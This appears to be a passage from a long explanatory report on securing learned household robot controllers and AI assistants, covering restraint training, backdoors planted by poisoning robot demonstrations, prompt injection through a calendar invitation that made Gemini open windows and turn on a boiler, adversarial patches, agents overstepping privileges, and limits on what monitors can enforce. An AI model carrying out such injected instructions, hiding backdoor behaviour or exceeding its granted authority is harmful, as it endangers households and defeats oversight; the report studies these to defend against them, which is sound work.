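Ordinary code could block the motors whenever the instruction is empty, but Jang and colleagues point out that this would cover only that case. π0.5 completed a task in 180 of 200 episodes when given the words "do something", and in 173 when given "xxx".

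### A prefix, a gate and fine-tuning

The researchers then compared three remedies. The first added the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. It never made any of the six checkpoints hold still. Three of them performed more unrequested tasks with it, and SmolVLA's success on real instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. These models apparently treat the sentence as more information about which task to choose.

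The second was a gate that compares two of the model's outputs before the arm moves. From the same camera images, the model generates one short sequence of movements for the actual instruction and another for an empty instruction. The gate lets the robot start only if the distance between the two sequences exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set from the model's random variation. For one GR00T checkpoint, the threshold was 1.179. The median distance was 2.670 for real instructions and 0.227 for "do something", so the gate could separate them easily.

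For the third remedy, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a GR00T model on 200 demonstrations. During training, they replaced 15% of the instructions with an empty string, a vague sentence or random letters, and made holding still the correct response to these. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

| Remedy | Episodes held still when the instruction named no task | Success on real instructions |
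|---|---|---|
| None, six checkpoints | 0% | 75.5–96.0% |
| Prefix, six checkpoints | 0% | 1.0–96.0% |
| Gate, five checkpoints | 96.0–100% | 67.5–97.0% |
| Gate, π0.5 | 66.0–100% | 73.5% (96.0% without the gate) |
| Fine-tuning, first run | 87.5–100% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning, second run | 1.0–57.0% | 91.5% |
| Fine-tuning, third run | 25.0–81.0% | 94.0% |

The gate worked best overall, but it operates outside the model, so it isn't trained restraint. It also failed with π0.5, where it blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes. A manufacturer would have to retest it for every new version of the model.

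The fine-tuned models did better than the table suggests. In 1,800 episodes where the instruction was blank, "do something" or "xxx", they never completed a task and almost never touched anything. Most of the failures were slow drift, in which tiny movements added up to more than 5 cm. A brake on the joints would prevent this drift.

The response to requests for absent objects is more worrying. The fine-tuned models moved every time they received such a request and completed some task in 66% to 70% of these episodes, about as often as a model without the special training. They had learned to recognise inputs that don't look like instructions, but not to check whether the task was possible. These results come from one simulated kitchen, and none of the tasks was dangerous.

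### Harmful reasons for ordinary chores

In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) changed the reason for a task while keeping the task possible. They took five tasks from the same simulated kitchen and added harmful purposes, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. They wrote each purpose in implied, direct and blunt versions, with a harmless reason of similar length for comparison.

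π0.5 completed the task in 97.1% of runs with a harmless reason and in 95.4% to 96.6% with a harmful one. A second VLA model, OpenVLA-OFT, looked much safer because it completed none of the harmful requests. But it completed none of the harmless ones either. Its training had included only short, fixed instructions, and any added reason made it fail.

Karne and Balaji also tested three text guards, which are language models that classify requests as safe or harmful. Developers built them for chatbots, but a robot's maker could use one to screen instructions. The guards flagged 92% to 98% of the blunt requests but at most 6% of the implied ones, although people recognised the harm in 82% of the implied requests. Most of the guards caught more than half of the implied-harm runs only when they were made strict enough to also flag about 10% of harmless instructions.

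It is debatable whether a robot should judge its owner's reasons at all. Someone who wants to poison a dog can ask the robot to put the cheese in the bowl without saying why, and neither a guard nor a well-trained controller would have grounds to block the request. Careless requests are a better argument for trained restraint. If an owner asks the robot to turn on the stove so that a toddler can warm his hands, a controller that ignores everything except "turn on the stove" will do it.

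A model may already contain the information needed to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones before it learns to control a robot. Karne and Balaji trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to separate the two. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The probes were almost perfect on the original language and vision-language models. After robot training, the score for implied harm fell by 0.20 in π0.5 and 0.27 in OpenVLA-OFT, while the score for explicit harm fell by only 0.03 and 0.14.

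This suggests that learning to move makes the knowledge harder to use, but the evidence isn't conclusive. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.97 or more on the same instructions, so the probes may have picked up vocabulary as well as meaning. The knowledge could also survive in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Karne and Balaji suggest including safety examples in the robot training to preserve the knowledge.

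### When the training includes refusals

These results don't show that training a controller for restraint would fail, because nobody had trained the six original checkpoints to wait or π0.5 to decline a request. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of model before and after refusal training.

HazardArena pairs safe tasks with dangerous ones that need almost the same movement. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. In another, it hands a baby a toy or a knife. If a robot can do the safe task but not the dangerous one, clumsiness is less likely to be the reason.

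Chen and colleagues also recorded how far the robot got. They counted an attempt when the gripper came within 10 cm of the relevant object, and a commitment when the robot was about to do something nearly irreversible. Recording these stages avoids mistaking a failure, such as dropping the knife just short of the baby, for restraint.

Four VLA models were first trained on safe demonstrations only. As they improved at the safe tasks, they also improved at the dangerous ones. At the end of training, π0, which preceded π0.5, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones, and it reached the point of commitment in 61% of the dangerous runs.

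The researchers then added an equal number of refusals to the demonstrations, in which the arm begins as if to carry out the dangerous instruction but returns to its resting position before the point of commitment. After this training, π0 completed 4% of the dangerous tasks and committed to 6%, while its success rate on safe tasks stayed at 36%.

The effect was even larger on a physical arm, in tests that used harmless stand-ins and a soft mannequin for the baby. Over five dangerous tasks with 100 trials each, π0 completed 198 trials without refusal training and 2 with it. Its average success on safe tasks rose from 46.0% to 47.4%, so the robot had clearly not become safe by refusing everything. Success changed more on some individual tasks. For example, it fell from 42% to 35% on the safe version of a task about discarding valuables.

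This is the best evidence that developers can train restraint into a VLA model. It is weaker evidence about hazards the developers did not foresee, because the refusal examples came from the same kinds of scene as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that look and sound alike, including the one with the baby. The model learned to avoid sockets and stoves more reliably than it learned who should not receive a knife. The advocates mainly argued that training would cover cases nobody had listed, and HazardArena does not establish that.

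Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to decide when to freeze the arm. The model caught 77% of dangerous cases on average, but none of those involving damage to or loss of belongings. Refusal training, by contrast, cut how often the physical arm threw away valuables from 41 times in 100 to none. A robot with both protections would probably avoid more harm than a robot with only one, since they fail on different cases.

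### Restraint in software agents

Researchers can more easily study whether restraint carries over to unfamiliar tasks when an agent works on a computer, because ordinary code can check which files and records it changed. Tu and Tu trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to apply least privilege when using a command terminal and outside tools.

Their measure turns the principle into arithmetic. Every action gets six scores between 0 and 1, for changing data, running code, reaching outside the system, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting changes. The vector z holds the highest score on each count during the whole task, and z_req holds the scores that the task justifies. The excess is

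Δ = max(z − z_req, 0),

which the researchers calculate separately for each of the six. If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a repair, any change to a file is excess. Training rewards finished work with adequate evidence and penalises excess authority. A forbidden attempt counts even if the system blocks it, so the model can't rely on the sandbox to keep its record clean.

After training, the share of runs on 500 new tasks that finished the job without overstepping rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and the share that overstepped fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The trained model also completed more tasks, so the drop in overstepping was not simply a result of attempting less. It made no errors in 1,020 runs on task types missing from its training, although these used the same tools and format as the training tasks.

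Two of Tu and Tu's results should make a robot manufacturer cautious. They trained the model three times and chose the best version for the full evaluation. On a smaller set of tasks, that version scored 97.63%, while the others scored 85.98% and 86.29%. The restraint also transferred poorly to ToolPrivBench, an outside test of whether a model picks a more powerful tool than it needs. The original model did so in 45.2% of cases and the trained one in 45.0%.

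A reminder to use the least authority reduced the rate to 41.2% for the original model and 37.9% for the trained one, so the training had some effect when combined with the reminder. When Tu and Tu added 400 tasks, half of them in the style of ToolPrivBench, the trained model's rate fell to 38.05% without a reminder and 26.65% with one. Like the refusal training in HazardArena, the training worked best on the kinds of cases the developers had thought to include.

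Tu and Tu conclude that learned restraint should supplement permission gates and sandboxes, because training cannot guarantee that a model will stay within its authority. At the rate in their best result, 0.79%, a home robot that did ten chores a day would overstep about once every 13 days. A family might accept that from a robot that picks up toys, but a robot that carries boiling water needs limits that hold when its training fails.

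## Which security assumptions fail when behaviour is learned

Limits that hold when training fails have to come from outside the model. Engineers have set such limits on ordinary programs for decades, and supporters of platform permissions expect the same methods to work on a learned controller. Supporters of task gates and trained restraint are less confident, because the methods rest on assumptions about how software behaves. Engineers usually assume that they can list what a program needs, that inspecting or signing its code shows what it will do, and that it keeps instructions separate from data. They also assume that its tests predict its behaviour on similar inputs, and that its parts affect one another only through declared channels.

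None of these assumptions strictly holds for software whose behaviour is specified either, as the open DJI and Shark servers showed, but people could trace those failures to particular settings.

### Listing a program's needs

An engineer can work out which permissions a conventional program needs by reading its code. If a thermostat program calls functions that read the temperature, read the clock and switch the boiler, it needs only those three permissions. If the next version also opens the microphone, a reviewer can see the change in the code and ask why.

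A learned controller can have an even shorter list of channels. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on VLA models that steer a robot arm with seven numbers at each step: three for the change in position, three for the change in rotation and one for the gripper. The program that carries these numbers to the motors needs almost no other permission. The engineer can list the channels in advance, but can't predict what the model will use them for, because that depends on the weights and the scene.

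A planner has many more channels and chooses which to use when the request arrives. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini assistants worked in early 2025. A language model received the request, divided it into tasks and assigned these to agents, which had tools for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive and Google Home. Because the owner might ask for anything, the assistant could reach all of these services, even though a question about Tuesday's meetings needs only the calendar.

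A fixed list of permissions still suits a device whose job the manufacturer sets at the factory, such as a vacuum. For a planner, the platform could grant permissions request by request, so that a question about Tuesday would give it access to the calendar but not the boiler. The platform would then have to predict which permissions each request needs, and if it uses another language model to do this, the predictions will sometimes be wrong. It should err towards granting too few permissions, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

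### What a signature proves

A manufacturer signs software by computing a short digital fingerprint of the file and sealing it with a secret key. The device recomputes the fingerprint before running the file, and the check fails if anyone has changed a single bit. For specified software, the signature can also show that the device is running the exact version that engineers read and approved.

A signature on a learned model proves which weights run but not how they behave, because nobody can read that from the weights. Somebody involved in the training may have planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. Without the trigger, the model works normally and passes its tests.

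Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. They consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier h that answers +1 or −1, for example "the way is clear" or "someone is there". A dishonest company returns a different classifier, h̃, and keeps a secret key. For any input x, the holder of the key can compute a slightly altered input x′ such that

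h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

How hard such a backdoor is to detect depends on what the customer can examine. If the customer can only submit inputs and read the answers, the company can plant a backdoor in any classifier, and no efficient method will find even one input on which the original classifier h and the backdoored version h̃ disagree. If the customer can also read the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple training methods. With either method, the company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the initial random numbers. Both results assume, as modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

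Training a VLA model is far more complicated than either of those methods, so the proof doesn't establish that a VLA model could hide a backdoor from somebody who reads its weights. It does show that testing alone can't clear a purchased classifier of backdoors. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to make one that persists through it.

### Backdoors in robot arms

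In practice, attackers may not need anything so refined. Li and colleagues altered 4% of the demonstrations used to train three VLA models. They wanted the arm to perform a movement chosen by the attacker whenever a certain object was in view and the instruction contained a certain phrase. They counted an attack as successful only if the arm reproduced the whole planned sequence.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no trigger | Attacker's sequence performed, trigger present |
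|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 87.6% | 75.4% |
| SpatialVLA, simulated | 61.0% | 51.6% |
| π0-fast, simulated | 75.5% | 48.2% |
| π0-fast, physical arm | 60.0% | 50.0% |

One of the attacker's sequences made the physical arm put a piece of fried chicken on a plate. The movement is harmless, and a limit on speed or force would not have blocked it. A manufacturer testing the arm on ordinary tasks would have seen only mediocre performance.

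The defences tested did poorly. Adding noise to the camera images did not change the success rate of the attack on OpenVLA. A language model that screened instructions for suspicious phrases reduced the rate from 75.4% to 54.7%. Putting a protective sentence before the instruction reduced it to zero, but the robot then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that poisoning 1% of the training data is enough to hijack a VLA model's whole trajectory. That would be 100 demonstrations in a collection of 10,000. Manufacturers that gather data from many homes and remote operators would find it hard to check every demonstration.

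### Defences that don't rely on reading the weights

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker can plant a backdoor purely through mislabelled training data, a defender can learn to detect its trigger. Let V(x) = 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on m examples labelled according to V. If this works, the model misbehaves exactly when V(x) = 1, apart from some errors, so the attacker's procedure is also a way to learn V from m examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a trigger detector about as accurate as the backdoor.

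A trigger therefore cannot be both easy to plant this way and impossible to reconstruct. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger and may have none until a robot has misbehaved. The proof also does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers, as in the 2022 constructions. Kaneko confirmed the pattern on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, not on robots.

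Another approach is to remove a backdoor without looking for it, much as people wash their hands without looking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y safely, pick a random number u and compute

P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

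The result is (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. All three calls to P are correct about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. If the user repeats the calculation with 101 different values of u and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1%. An attacker would gain nothing by making P fail on one particular sum, because none of the calls asks P for that sum directly.

The method works because addition has a known structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical functions. A thermostat's heating demand might be roughly linear in the difference between indoor and target temperature, so the method could conceivably work there. Detecting a toddler in a camera image is not close to any such function. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence.

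The same work explains why noise is a weak defence. Averaging a model's answers over slightly altered versions of an input helps only if most of those answers are uncorrupted, and an attacker can corrupt the answers to all nearby inputs. This may be why adding noise did not protect OpenVLA.

A manufacturer could also demand proof that the training ran as agreed, including the choice of random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss such proofs in the 2022 paper and note that they require considerably more work from the trainer than honest training does. The proofs help only a customer who supplies the whole training recipe and buys computing time. A company that downloads a finished VLA model and adapts it has no training run to verify. The company can record where the model and data came from, sign the result and treat the model as untrusted code.

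### Keeping instructions apart from data

Suppose a heating app stores a name for each room in a database. If the app pastes the name into the database command, an attacker can name a room with a fragment of code and make the database run it. The app can completely prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by sending the command with a blank for the name and sending the name separately. The database then never treats the name as a command.

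*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent of the remedy for SQL injection. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next one. The owner's request and a note on the fridge both arrive as tokens, and the model has no mechanism that treats them as different kinds of input. Developers can mark the note as data or train the model to give more weight to the owner's words, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not create a boundary.

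David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as the vacuum's diagnostics program, by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. A language model has no reliable way to make that check. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. David C says only that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He is right to be cautious, because his argument is about how current models work and doesn't rule out a different design.

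Nassi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in an apartment. An attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation whose title contains an instruction. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events, the assistant reads the title, and the instruction enters its context along with everything else. In the demonstration, Gemini then opened the windows and turned on the boiler. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* adds that Gemini acted when the user thanked it for the summary, so the action might have looked like a response to the user.

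The researchers carried out 14 attacks, all on their own accounts, and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. Their rating combines impact with likelihood, which is the average of six scores between 0 and 3. For example, suppose a beginner (3) can prepare an attack with a laptop (3) in less than a day (3) and launch it at any time (3). If the attack also requires the victim's email address (2) and a routine question from the victim (2), its likelihood is 16/6 ≈ 2.7, or "very likely". Opening a window counts as a severe safety impact because a burglar could climb in, so an attack this likely that opens a window is a "very high" risk.

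That score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts it. Engadget reports that such attacks are "exceedingly rare", though difficult to defend against. Burglars still have simpler ways into most homes. The attacks may become more common if assistants gain control of more locks, ovens and robots.

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and Google responded with more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of web links and classifiers that look for injected instructions. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", even though the researchers had recorded videos of all 14 working on its products. The researchers estimated that mitigations could lower the risks to between very low and medium. Of Google's measures, user confirmation fits the NCSC argument best, because ordinary code can require it before a window opens,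 whatever the model has read.

David C recommends limits of this kind, which don't depend on a language model. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes information from that party. Under this rule, an assistant may not operate the boiler while reading a stranger's invitation, because the stranger may not operate it.

The rule that a controller loses privileges after reading untrusted text suits an assistant that reads one message at a time better than a robot with cameras. A kitchen is full of text written by strangers, such as cereal boxes, letters and medicine labels, so a robot that followed the rule strictly would lose nearly all its privileges as soon as it looked around. Designers could instead have a model with no access to tools read the scene and return only fixed values, such as "mug, left shelf". Provenance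 labels like those in AuthGuard-R, which keep each value linked to its source, are more flexible.

### Predicting behaviour from tests

A thermostat rule that switches the heating on below 7 °C has one boundary. An engineer who reads the code and tests it at 6.9 °C and 7.1 °C can be fairly sure how it behaves at 3 °C and 12 °C. A neural network that takes camera images as input can't be tested this way, because the boundaries between its responses run through a space with far too many dimensions.

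A simple calculation shows why random tests miss the worst cases. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose a model scores the image by multiplying each number by a weight of size m, positive or negative, and adding up the results. If noise changes each number by ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about

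εm√n ≈ 388εm.

If an attacker chooses the direction of each change so that all of them push the score the same way, the score moves by εmn, or 388 times as far as with random noise. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave similarly for small changes. A model can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail when an attacker computes a change of the same size.

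A printed pattern greatly changes a small part of the image, and an attacker can put it in a room without touching the robot's software. Li and colleagues tested several such patterns in simulation. Two of them made OpenVLA fail every task. SpatialVLA failed 39% to 55% of its tasks, depending on the pattern, and π0-fast failed 25% with the only pattern the researchers could apply to it.

These failure rates include tasks that the robot would have failed anyway. The backdoored models offer a rough baseline, because the researchers also ran them with no trigger or pattern in view. OpenVLA then failed about 12% of its tasks, SpatialVLA 39% and π0-fast 25%. By that comparison, the patterns ruined OpenVLA's performance but may have had little or no effect on the other two models. The effect of a printed pattern on the physical arm is also uncertain, because π0-fast failed 42.5% of its tasks with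 the pattern, while its backdoored version failed 40% of ordinary tasks with no trigger present.

In a stronger result, computed changes to the whole camera image stopped the arm from moving in 95% of trials with OpenVLA, 73% with SpatialVLA and 60% with π0-fast. An attacker would need access to the camera feed to make these changes. A frozen arm is usually safer than a moving one, but an owner who depends on the robot still loses the use of it.

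Developers can train a model on such attacks or choose a more resistant one, but they can't easily certify the result. If somebody could plant an undetectable backdoor in an ideal training method, one that otherwise produced models with no such weaknesses, the customer could not tell a robust model from one that an attacker can fool on every input. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. A bump sensor doesn't depend on the image, so it can provide some of the assurance that the tests were supposed to give.

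### Repairing one fault at a time

When programmers correct one line of a specified program, they can compare the two versions and retest the functions that use that line. Retraining a model changes weights that many behaviours share, and comparing the old and new weights does not show which behaviours have changed.

The three fine-tuning runs by Jang and colleagues differed only in their random seeds but produced models that differed greatly in restraint. Training for a new skill can also weaken an old one. Li and colleagues found that their backdoors grew stronger during training, then faded as the model saw more ordinary demonstrations. It is good that backdoors can fade, but a habit of refusing dangerous requests might fade in the same way if later training data contained no refusals.

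Developers often compress a learned controller to fit it on a small chip, by removing weights from its network or storing them less precisely. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) warn in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* that this can change the controller's actions unpredictably and that it invalidates any guarantee established for the original. A manufacturer therefore has to repeat all its tests on the exact version it ships, after every update. It can also correct some faults without changing the weights. If a new version swings a robot's arm too fast, for example, a lower speed cap fixes that one fault.

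### Routes that nobody declared

The designer of a specified program chooses its inputs and outputs, and the program doesn't look for others. An attacker may still find an unintended route, such as the confused deputy in the vacuum, but somebody has to search for it. Training is itself a search that keeps whatever improves the score, including effects the designer didn't know about.

In *The Evolved Radio* (2002), Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search repeatedly altered the connections between transistors and kept the versions that scored best. One successful circuit had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The circuit had no declared radio input, and nobody had thought to forbid one.

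A household robot's sensors can also pick up more than their names suggest. *Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner* (Sami et al., 2020) showed that a vacuum's laser rangefinder can be used to recover sound. Speech and music make nearby objects, such as a rubbish bin, vibrate slightly, which alters the reflected laser light. The attack identified spoken digits with about 91% accuracy. A permission list that denied the controller a microphone but allowed it the raw rangefinder signal would not have prevented this.

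The rangefinder's rotation offers some protection. Suppose it turns five times a second and takes 360 readings per turn. A beam resting on one object takes 1,800 readings a second, enough to capture vibrations up to 900 Hz, which includes part of the range of speech. When the beam is turning, it passes the object only five times a second and can't capture vibrations above 2.5 Hz. A circuit that switches off the laser whenever the rotation stops would prevent this eavesdropping without any knowledge of what the controller has learned. The platform could also pass on distances but withhold the brightness of the reflections.

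Both cases show that a list of declared channels can be incomplete, and that a search can find a missing channel without anyone intending it. Neither involved a household controller learning to evade a check, because computer chips don't choose goals and people designed the vacuum attack. A controller whose weights stay fixed after it leaves the factory can't keep searching in the owner's home. One that keeps learning there might, particularly if it is rewarded for finishing chores and blocked attempts don't affect the reward. Penalising blocked attempts, as Tu and Tu did, removes some of the incentive.

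Language-driven assistants can connect declared channels in ways nobody planned. Google had given Gemini permission to read the calendar and to operate the home. Because the same model handled both, Nassi and colleagues could use a calendar invitation to control the boiler. They also used the assistant to open other apps, including Zoom, which streamed video of the user. An engineer who checked each permission separately would have found nothing wrong. The remedy is to check combinations of permissions, for example by blocking the home controls while text from outside remains in the assistant's context.

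### Limits that don't depend on learning

Memory isolation, network filters and motor limits don't rest on any of these assumptions. Let f be a controller and let L be a limiter that replaces any command outside a permitted set U with one inside it. Then

L(f(x)) ∈ U for every f and every x.

Limits enforced outside the model hold whether the model is well trained, backdoored, untrained or following a note it read on the fridge. The processor checks memory addresses against the permitted range in the same way for every program. A router set to block unknown addresses drops packets sent to them, regardless of what led the model to send them.

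By contrast, a claim that a trained model will stay within U applies to one set of weights and, strictly, only to the inputs somebody has tested. This is a good reason to build the limiter first and then train the model to stay within U. The limiter is software or hardware built to a specification, so engineers can still read, sign and repair it line by line.

The filter protects only against what U covers. The poisoned arm that put the chicken on a plate stayed within every limit on force and speed, so a filter that enforced only those limits would not have stopped it. A printed pattern or a backdoor could also defeat a filter that relies on a learned model to find the objects around an arm.

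### Controllers small enough to verify

Some control engineers reply that not every learned controller has to be opaque. In October 2026 Cao and colleagues presented neural controllers that range from 0.5 kilobytes, with about 19 parameters, to 7.5 kilobytes, with about 1,600. On a cheap microcontroller, each decision took at most 0.26 ms, less than 2.6% of the time available, and the timing varied by less than 25 nanoseconds. Such a controller could run on the small chip beside a motor.

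The controllers handle two tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and flying a small four-rotor drone. Both tasks have written limits, such as keeping the cart within 35 cm of the centre and the pole within 0.8 radians of upright. The controllers receive only a few numbers about position, angle and speed (four for the cart and twelve for the drone). They receive no images or text, so written text around them, such as a note on the fridge, can't influence them.

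In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026), a search program makes random changes to the controller's weights and moves them in the direction that improves the score and reduces violations. It then runs the resulting controller in simulation from many random starting states, with random disturbances. The controller passes if no run breaks a limit. Otherwise, the program adds the failing case to its training set, continues the search and restarts verification.

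A pass means that, with 99% confidence, the controller will break a limit or miss its performance target in at most 1% of scenarios drawn in the same way. As with the harmless runs of LEASH, the number of runs needed, N, follows from 0.99^N = 0.01, which gives

N = ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2,

so a fixed test would need 459 runs without a failure. The number does not depend on the size of the network, which makes the method attractive. In principle, an engineer could test a much larger controller this way, if a simulator could produce realistic scenarios for it.

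Ordinary training does not ensure that a controller stays within its limits. Curcio and colleagues trained controllers with four versions of reinforcement learning. The controllers' average rewards levelled off at similar values, which developers often take as a sign that training has worked. Yet the controllers broke their limits in 2.55% to 54.05% of scenarios, depending on the method, the task and the range of starting states.

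Curcio and colleagues report that the range of starting states the method verified as safe was 6.14 times as large as the range guaranteed by a conventional calculation for the cart, and 224 times as large for the drone. If these factors measure volume, the gains are smaller than they sound and about the same per dimension for both systems. The cart has four dimensions and the drone twelve, and both 6.14^(1/4) and 224^(1/12) are about 1.57, so each dimension grew by about 57% on average.

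### What statistical verification leaves out

The guarantee allows failures in up to 1% of scenarios. A robot that met 50 new scenarios a day could fail every other day and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only a limited period after each start.

If the 1% risk of a mistaken pass applies to each attempt, the total risk grows with repeated attempts. A search that produced 20 bad controllers in a row would have up to a 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% chance of passing at least one. Engineers can avoid this by applying a stricter test to each attempt.

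The guarantee also assumes that scenarios are random, but an attacker can choose them. If a backdoor's trigger appeared in one random scenario in a million, 459 runs would have about a 0.05% chance of including it. Statistical verification is therefore a poor test for backdoors, though it is a good one for ordinary mistakes.

Most importantly, the scenarios come from a simulator. Cao and colleagues tested controllers that add a learned correction to a conventional controller. In simulation, these passed verification at every network size, and for the drone they were safe over a larger range of starting states than the purely learned controllers. On the real drone, the combined controller crashed at both control speeds, while the purely learned one completed the course. They attribute the crashes to the conventional part, which relied on an inaccurate model of the drone.

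That result also weakens Curcio and colleagues' proposal to judge whether a controller is ready for use by the size of its verified range. Within their own method, controllers with a larger range did transfer better. But the controller that crashed had the larger range of the two, so size can be misleading when the designs differ.

The method could suit a learned thermostat, whose inputs might be two temperatures, the hour and whether anyone is at home. Cao and colleagues also suggest placing small controllers near the individual joints of humanoid robots, which might make part of the robot's balance checkable. They have not tested the method on either thermostats or humanoid joints. Applying it to a planner or a VLA model would require a simulator that generates realistic kitchens, visitors and requests, and a written test for whether each run went wrong. A small verified controller beneath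 a VLA model would make the arm follow its targets more reliably, even when the owner had not asked for those targets.

| Assumption | Why it works for specified software | Why it fails for a learned controller | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can list a program's needs in advance | The code names every resource it uses | The channels are known but their uses are not, and a planner chooses its tools for each request | A fixed list for fixed jobs, and temporary permissions for each request |
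| Inspecting or signing the code settles what it will do | Reviewers can read the version they sign | A signature identifies the weights, which may contain a backdoor | Control over data and training, with the model treated as untrusted code |
| Instructions stay apart from data | The program sends them separately | A language model processes both as the same kind of input | Checks in ordinary code, and fewer privileges while the model reads outside text |
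| Tests predict nearby behaviour, and repairs stay local | Engineers can find the boundaries and the changed lines | Small computed changes can alter the response, and retraining changes shared weights | Full retesting of every version, outside limits, and statistical verification of small controllers |
| Parts interact only through declared channels | The program does not search for other routes | Training can exploit unplanned effects, and one model can link separate permissions | Restricted sensors, checks on combinations of permissions, and fixed weights in the home |

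## Whether a task's limits can be written down and observed

A limiter outside the model can keep every command within a permitted set only if someone has written that set down and the device can detect when a command would fall outside it. Supporters of platform permissions and motion limits think engineers can meet both conditions for the worst harms. Supporters of trained restraint reply that much of what a household cares about can't be written as a rule, or can be written only as a rule that no sensor can check. Part of this dispute can be settled mathematically.

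### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch one run of a program and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls, reference monitors and most operating-system permissions work this way. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows at a definite moment and cannot be put right afterwards. More exactly, let P be the set of runs that obey the rule. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a beginning, σ₁…σᵢ, such that

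σ₁…σᵢτ ∉ P for every continuation τ.

"Safety" is a technical term here. "Never ring the doorbell" is a safety property, although ringing it hurts nobody.

| Rule | When a violation shows | Can a monitor enforce it by halting the device? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the bedroom | When a wheel crosses the threshold | Yes |
| Keep the blender off for three minutes after a child comes in | When the blender starts | Yes |
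| Finish the mopping | At no definite moment | No |
| Turn off the stove within ten minutes of cooking | When the ten minutes are up | No |
| Reveal nothing about who is home | In no single run | No |

A monitor can never declare that a robot has broken a rule to eventually mop the whole kitchen, because a robot that has mopped half the floor might still mop the rest. Halting the robot would only ensure that the floor stays unfinished. An unfinished floor is a nuisance, but some protective duties have the same form, such as closing the freezer or putting the knives away.

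The stove rule has a definite moment of violation, so it is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by halting the robot because time keeps passing. Schneider noticed this exception, and Basin, Jugé and colleagues turned it into an exact condition in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012). They divide events into those a monitor can block and those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. Roughly, a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens through an event it can block. It can enforce the blender rule because it can block the blender's switch.

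A robot's momentum is also something a monitor can only observe, so the monitor has to enforce a stricter rule and brake the robot while there is still room to stop.

### Rules about more than one run

Whether a robot has kept a secret cannot be checked from a single run, because what its report reveals depends on what it would have done on other days. Suppose a vacuum starts at ten and reports at 10:40 that it has finished. If it starts only when everyone has left, an outsider can infer from the report that the house is empty. The same report does not reveal whether anyone is home if the vacuum would have done the same in a full house.

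Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named such rules hyperproperties, meaning conditions on the whole set of runs a system can produce. The harm budget used to train SafeVLA is also a hyperproperty, since it limits an average over runs.

An update can break a hyperproperty without adding any new behaviour. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Someone who sees a 1 learns nothing about the secret, because the program could have output 1 whatever the secret was. A new version that always outputs the secret produces only outputs the old one could have produced, but it leaks the secret every time. Similarly, an update could restrict a vacuum that might start at any hour to the hours when nobody is home. Its start times would then reveal when the home is empty, but a reviewer who looked only for new behaviour would approve the update.

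A monitor can still protect a secret by enforcing a stricter rule that guarantees secrecy. For example, it could block every message from the vacuum, but the owner would then get no alert when the bin is full. Schneider points out that stricter rules always risk forbidding acceptable behaviour, and the most extreme rule forbids everything.

### Monitors that can alter actions

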